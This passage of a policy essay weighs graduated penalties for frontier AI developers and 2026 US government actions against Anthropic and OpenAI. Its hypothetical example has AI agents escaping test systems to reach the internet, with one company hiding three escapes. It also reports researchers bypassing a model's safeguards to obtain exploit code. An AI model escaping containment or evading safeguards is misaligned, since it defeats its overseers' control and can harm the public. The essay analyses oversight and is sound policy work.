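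| **4. Suspension** | A concealed serious near miss, or a model that the company cannot contain | No training of more capable models; new models may do only safety work | Outsiders confirm the repair; the order lapses after 60 days unless the regulator renews it with reasons |

As in banking, the regulator could move a company to the next, stricter step after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing. It might do this if a single escape were so serious that a repair plan would not be enough, even if the company had reported the escape on time.

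Suppose the leader's agents escape from a test and reach the internet. They harm nobody, and the company reports the escape two days later. It goes to step 2, isolates the model and repairs its monitoring, which delays its research by a week. The nearest follower is three months behind. Its agents have escaped three times in eight months, each time from the same unmonitored test system, and it has told nobody. An embedded evaluator finds the escapes in the company's records, and the follower goes to step 4.

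If the follower makes no progress during a 60-day suspension, the leader's lead grows from three months to nearly five. A leader-only rule would instead have slowed the company that reported its single near miss and helped its rival, which hid three, to overtake it. The graduated trigger is clearly better for safety in this example. It also strengthens the leader's position, so a government worried about concentrated power would need a separate remedy.

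The example depends on the evaluator finding the records. If nobody found them, the follower would stay at step 1 and the honest leader would be the only company that had to make a repair.

### Whether penalties teach companies to hide failures

The main objection to any such system is that companies will stop reporting incidents if reports lead to restrictions. They might even stop looking for incidents, because a company cannot be accused of hiding something it never found.

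The temptation to hide a near miss depends on the penalties and the chance of getting caught. In the example, the leader loses seven days if it discloses a near miss, and at least 60 if it hides one and somebody finds it. A company that cared only about lost time would disclose whenever the chance of discovery was above 7/60, or about 12 percent. If every disclosed near miss led to a 30-day stop, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. Lenient treatment of disclosed incidents therefore gives companies a reason to disclose even when inspectors miss most of what companies hide.

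Aviation has tested this idea for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded in 1976 with a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

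In Denmark, a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers and pilots from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, again with exceptions for accidents and sabotage. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase, and more reports do not prove that flying became safer. Still, such a large increase suggests that fear of punishment had kept controllers from reporting many incidents.

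Both schemes mainly protect individuals who made honest mistakes, and a company has more to gain from abusing such protection. The FAA also lets companies avoid fines by disclosing their own violations and fixing them. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required checks for cracks, then kept flying some of them before checking them. An FAA supervisor allowed this. The airline eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. An AI company should likewise lose its protection if it reports an escape and goes on running the same test.

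The two Boeing restrictions and the Cruise case also show why reporting cannot replace inspection. Boeing had a voluntary safety programme, but the NTSB found that it was inadequate and did not identify risks in advance. Cruise also gave federal regulators an incomplete written account of its crash. It later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors credited the company for investigating itself and cooperating afterwards. The fine was small compared with the loss of its permits, which suggests that lost time would also deter a frontier developer from concealment better than a fine would.

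A company that is protected from penalties must still fix the problem. The FAA grounded Alaska Airlines' aircraft along with other airlines', even though Boeing had left out the bolts, because passengers needed protection whoever was at fault. An AI regulator would similarly have to isolate an escaped model even if the company had reported the escape at once. This would still delay the company, so protection from penalties would reduce its incentive to hide the escape but not eliminate it.

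Confidentiality would help less in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and rivals could probably guess whose unreleased model had escaped. A regulator could keep a report from the public for a few weeks while the company made repairs, but it would have to warn other developers quickly about any weakness they might share. Companies would have to rely mostly on a legal promise of lighter treatment, and staff who reported their employer would need their own protection.

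## Whether government can be trusted with the power to slow a company

A graduated trigger protects the public only if officials use it against companies whose controls failed, not companies they dislike. In 2026 the US government intervened against individual AI companies at least three times without a law written for that purpose. Those cases are the best evidence of how it might use a stronger power.

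### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first case began as a contract dispute. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

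Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The official reason was that Anthropic might tamper with its models. But the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had identified no supply chain risk before March. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo that relied on the claim that Anthropic would have backdoor access to Claude after the military installed it. The government later abandoned that claim.

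The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the first designation was "illegal and baseless". Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) holds that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and gave the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare the same company essential to national security, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards.

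In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It was enough for the majority that Anthropic trains the model and can build restrictions into it. They attributed the designation to the failed contract talks rather than to Anthropic's public statements (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). The dissenter, Judge Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

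The Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work for now, but Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

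The Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier, as Lin accepted. A military also has good reason not to want a contractor deciding which lawful operations its software will support. But safety came up in the dispute mainly as Anthropic's reason for keeping the two restrictions, and nobody claimed that Claude was about to escape or help a terrorist.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Safety was a more plausible reason for the government to act in June. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for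 everyone.

Commerce used export control law, citing the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. The department had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. Six days after the directive, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter questioning what the new use of export law would mean for other AI companies.

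Anthropic also disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the order gave no details of the security concern, that the flaws Fable had found were minor, and that other companies' public models could find them. Commerce never published its reasons. It let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted all controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard that blocked the technique.

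In the settlement, Anthropic also promised to work with the government on protocols for future models and gave designated government partners more early access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The reason was again cybersecurity, since both sides considered the model about as capable as Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed but said this should not become normal practice. It released the model to everyone on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's CAISI had tested it.

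Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied having cleared the release and said "no such permission is required or granted". An executive order Trump signed on 2 June rules out compulsory licensing of AI models. Yet CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was deciding who could use the newest models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves.

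The request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that the June directive was simply another attack on Anthropic. Still, Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request, even though officials considered their models comparable. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and OpenAI had not released GPT-5.6.

All three interventions came before the attack on Hugging Face, and none responded to a company's lead or to poor supervision of its internal models. But the June directive affected Anthropic's internal work, because for two weeks it also covered the company's foreign employees. Officials can therefore already disrupt a developer's research without any AI law.

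### Whether the leaders would write the rules

Officials might also use the power to benefit the companies they are meant to restrain. The standard statement of this concern is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their benefit. A rule that keeps out newcomers can be worth billions to a few companies, so they lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to oppose it. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers used them, and to set lower limits where railways relied on short journeys and so faced more competition from trucks.

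David Sacks's charge against Amodei fits this theory. Suppose that audits, evaluators and extra security cost every developer $100 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on these measures, while a startup with $200 million would spend half. Lowe Doescher (2026) adds a motive in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, arguing that Anthropic cannot let AI become more competitive unless its revenue keeps accelerating. But motive is hard to establish, because a leading company that feared its technology would ask for much the same law as one that wanted protection from competitors.

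Exemptions address the simplest version of the criticism. Under a $500 million revenue threshold like SB 53's, the startup in the example would pay nothing.

The rules would also hurt the leading companies badly. A waiting period delays whichever company has the best new model, and a blocked release does the most damage when the model would have sold well. Anthropic found this out in June, when it lost its two best models for nearly three weeks. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Sacks tracing the government's scrutiny to Amodei's own warnings about Mythos. If Anthropic was warning officials to gain an advantage, the warnings had the opposite effect.

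But neither reply helps a company growing into a serious challenger. The exemption ends when its revenue passes $500 million, and at $600 million the same rules would cost it a sixth of its revenue. Investors would anticipate that cost. A better design would fund evaluators through a levy that rises with revenue, much as American national banks pay for their supervisors according to their assets.

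Rules that cost the leading companies money may still protect their position, since a company may gladly give up some profit if the rules also hold back its rivals. Much of the danger of company influence comes after a law passes, when an agency has to decide what counts as a dangerous capability. Few people outside the companies can judge that, so the agency will consult and hire people who work there.

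A rule that slowed only the leader would reverse the incentives, because the leader would have no reason to want it and every follower would gain by persuading officials that the leader was dangerous. The June directive began with a report from Amazon, which had little to gain from hurting Anthropic because it was a large shareholder. But a rival could send a similar report, and officials would need the expertise to judge whether the flaw it described was serious.

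Voluntary agreements do not avoid capture either. On 3 December the companies in the White House accord agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January, and to aim for a committee of each company's own board to review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That gives the industry more control over its own rules than any of the three main bills in Congress would.

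### A power to punish

Hegseth's ultimatum shows how officials could abuse this power. Anthropic could have escaped the designation by signing a contract, without fixing anything. An official who could halt training could make a much stronger threat, because a company that loses defence work can still sell to other customers, while one that cannot train falls behind within months. The official might demand that the company drop its limits on surveillance, or that it make its models praise the president.

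The US government has already tried to influence what models say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covered only government purchases, but if companies needed a licence to train models, the government could impose the same standards on models that everyone uses.

Officials might be able to slow a company without issuing an order. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 about two weeks after Commerce forced Anthropic's models off the market. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the limits as voluntary, but a company that has just watched this happen to its main rival is not entirely free to refuse. Informal pressure also leaves no decision for a court to review.

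The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes selective punishment easier. If a company is a supply chain risk because it could manipulate its software, then every frontier developer is one, since they all train and update their models, and officials can apply the label to whichever one they want. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

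### Comparing the safeguards

The usual protections against abuse would each have changed something in 2026.

| Safeguard | Effect on the 2026 cases | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Commerce would have had to show that Fable 5 crossed a published line | Lawmakers word it so broadly that every company meets it |
| Independent agency | Hegseth and Lutnick could not have given the orders | The president dismisses its leaders, or the industry captures it |
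| Judicial review | Anthropic could have made officials produce their evidence | Judges defer on national security or rule too late |
| Expiry after 60 days | The Pentagon would have had to justify its designation again four times by December | Officials renew it as a matter of routine |

Fixed triggers offer the most protection when they depend on conduct, such as hiding an escape, because a company's opinions cannot set them off. A trigger based on what a company might do offers much less protection. The D.C. Circuit found the phrase "otherwise manipulate" in the supply chain law sufficient. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for ranking how serious a bypass is. That scale could provide a precise trigger for cases like Fable 5 if the companies did not make the final decision on the ranking.

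Congress can no longer count on an agency staying independent of the president. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept the president from firing the head of the federal consumer finance agency at will, and in 2025 it let Trump remove members of two federal boards while their lawsuits continued. The three main AI bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department rather than an independent agency. The commerce secretary signed the June directive, and the president can fire the secretary at will.

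The courts acted faster than the dates of their final rulings suggest. Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth announced it (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second on 8 April. It weighed a limited financial loss to one company against interfering with the military during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Both courts then took until late summer or autumn to decide the cases, long enough for a developer to train two generations of models, so the early ruling matters most to a company under a stop order.

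A law could let the regulator act at once in an emergency but make its order lapse after perhaps ten days unless a judge confirmed it. The regulator would have to justify the order quickly, and an escaped model would not stay in use while the order was being challenged. If the law also required orders to be based on a company's conduct and set an expiry date for longer ones, it would protect companies better than the regulator's formal independence would. A judge might still accept any mention of national security, so the law should also state that a company's speech and its refusal to sign a contract are not grounds for an order.

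### What officials know and how fast they can act

An honest official can still restrain the wrong company. Lin found that the Pentagon's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology worked, which the company could have cleared up if anyone had asked. The Commerce Department wrote an order about foreigners that inadvertently shut out Americans. Officials might have avoided both mistakes by talking to Anthropic's engineers first, so part of the competence problem is a lack of procedure.

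The government would still lack expertise. When CAISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. That was sensible, but an agency that needs a company to explain its model may miss what the company leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 showed that a government body can find serious problems in a frontier model, and can also cause them by leaving internet access on.

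Even a good test would restrain many sound companies if dangerous models were rare. Suppose officials assess 20 major models a year and one is truly dangerous. They catch a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly flag 10 percent of the safe ones. In an average year they would issue 0.8 correct stop orders and 1.9 mistaken ones, so about 70 percent of their orders would stop a safe model. That could be tolerable if a mistaken order lasted ten days and a missed danger could kill many people, but it would be much harder to defend if each order lasted six months.

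Government may also act too slowly. The voluntary reviews under the June executive order can take up to 30 days, a third of the time a fast developer takes to build a model. By late June the government had not set up the process, and companies were unsure which agency was in charge. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would be slower still, with an 18-month delay. But CAISI finished testing GPT-5.6 within two weeks of the White House's request, so officials can keep up with a single release when they give it priority.

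Congress could keep the rules current by letting an agency change the tests and thresholds without a new law. But the more the agency can change, the less a fixed trigger restrains it. Congress could reasonably let the agency update technical tests quickly, while deciding for itself what kinds of conduct justify a stop and how long a stop may last.

### When no law exists

Doing nothing leaves the decision with a company's executives. If they are wrong about an internal model, people who never used it may suffer, and those people cannot vote the executives out. Officials face some checks, which are slow and often partisan, but a company's internal decisions face fewer. Lin ruled against the president, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic committee chairs in Congress have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry.

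The 2026 cases also suggest that government will intervene in AI companies even without an AI law. The administration began by scrapping safety reviews, but within 18 months it was deciding who could use new models, which Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes as a shift toward interventionism. It did so with procurement law, export law and requests. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety rules, told CNN that the government should be able to recall dangerous models but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that without wider safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through private orders to single companies. Anthropic responded to the directive by asking for a legal process that would let government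 block unsafe releases.

Even after a new law passed, an official who found its safeguards inconvenient could go back to export controls. In its October draft, Anthropic tried to prevent this by barring other agencies from suspending a model, but the power the draft did grant was so narrow that officials could seldom have used it. The bar would make more sense alongside a regulator that could act on a concealed escape or a repeated failure, without waiting for an imminent catastrophe. Commerce could still control the shipment of model weights abroad, which is much closer to what Congress wrote export law for.

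A power to stop training would go further than anything the government did in 2026, and its safeguards would depend partly on the restraint of the people using it. Three weeks after Trump signed an order against compulsory approval, his staff asked OpenAI to limit its model to customers they approved.
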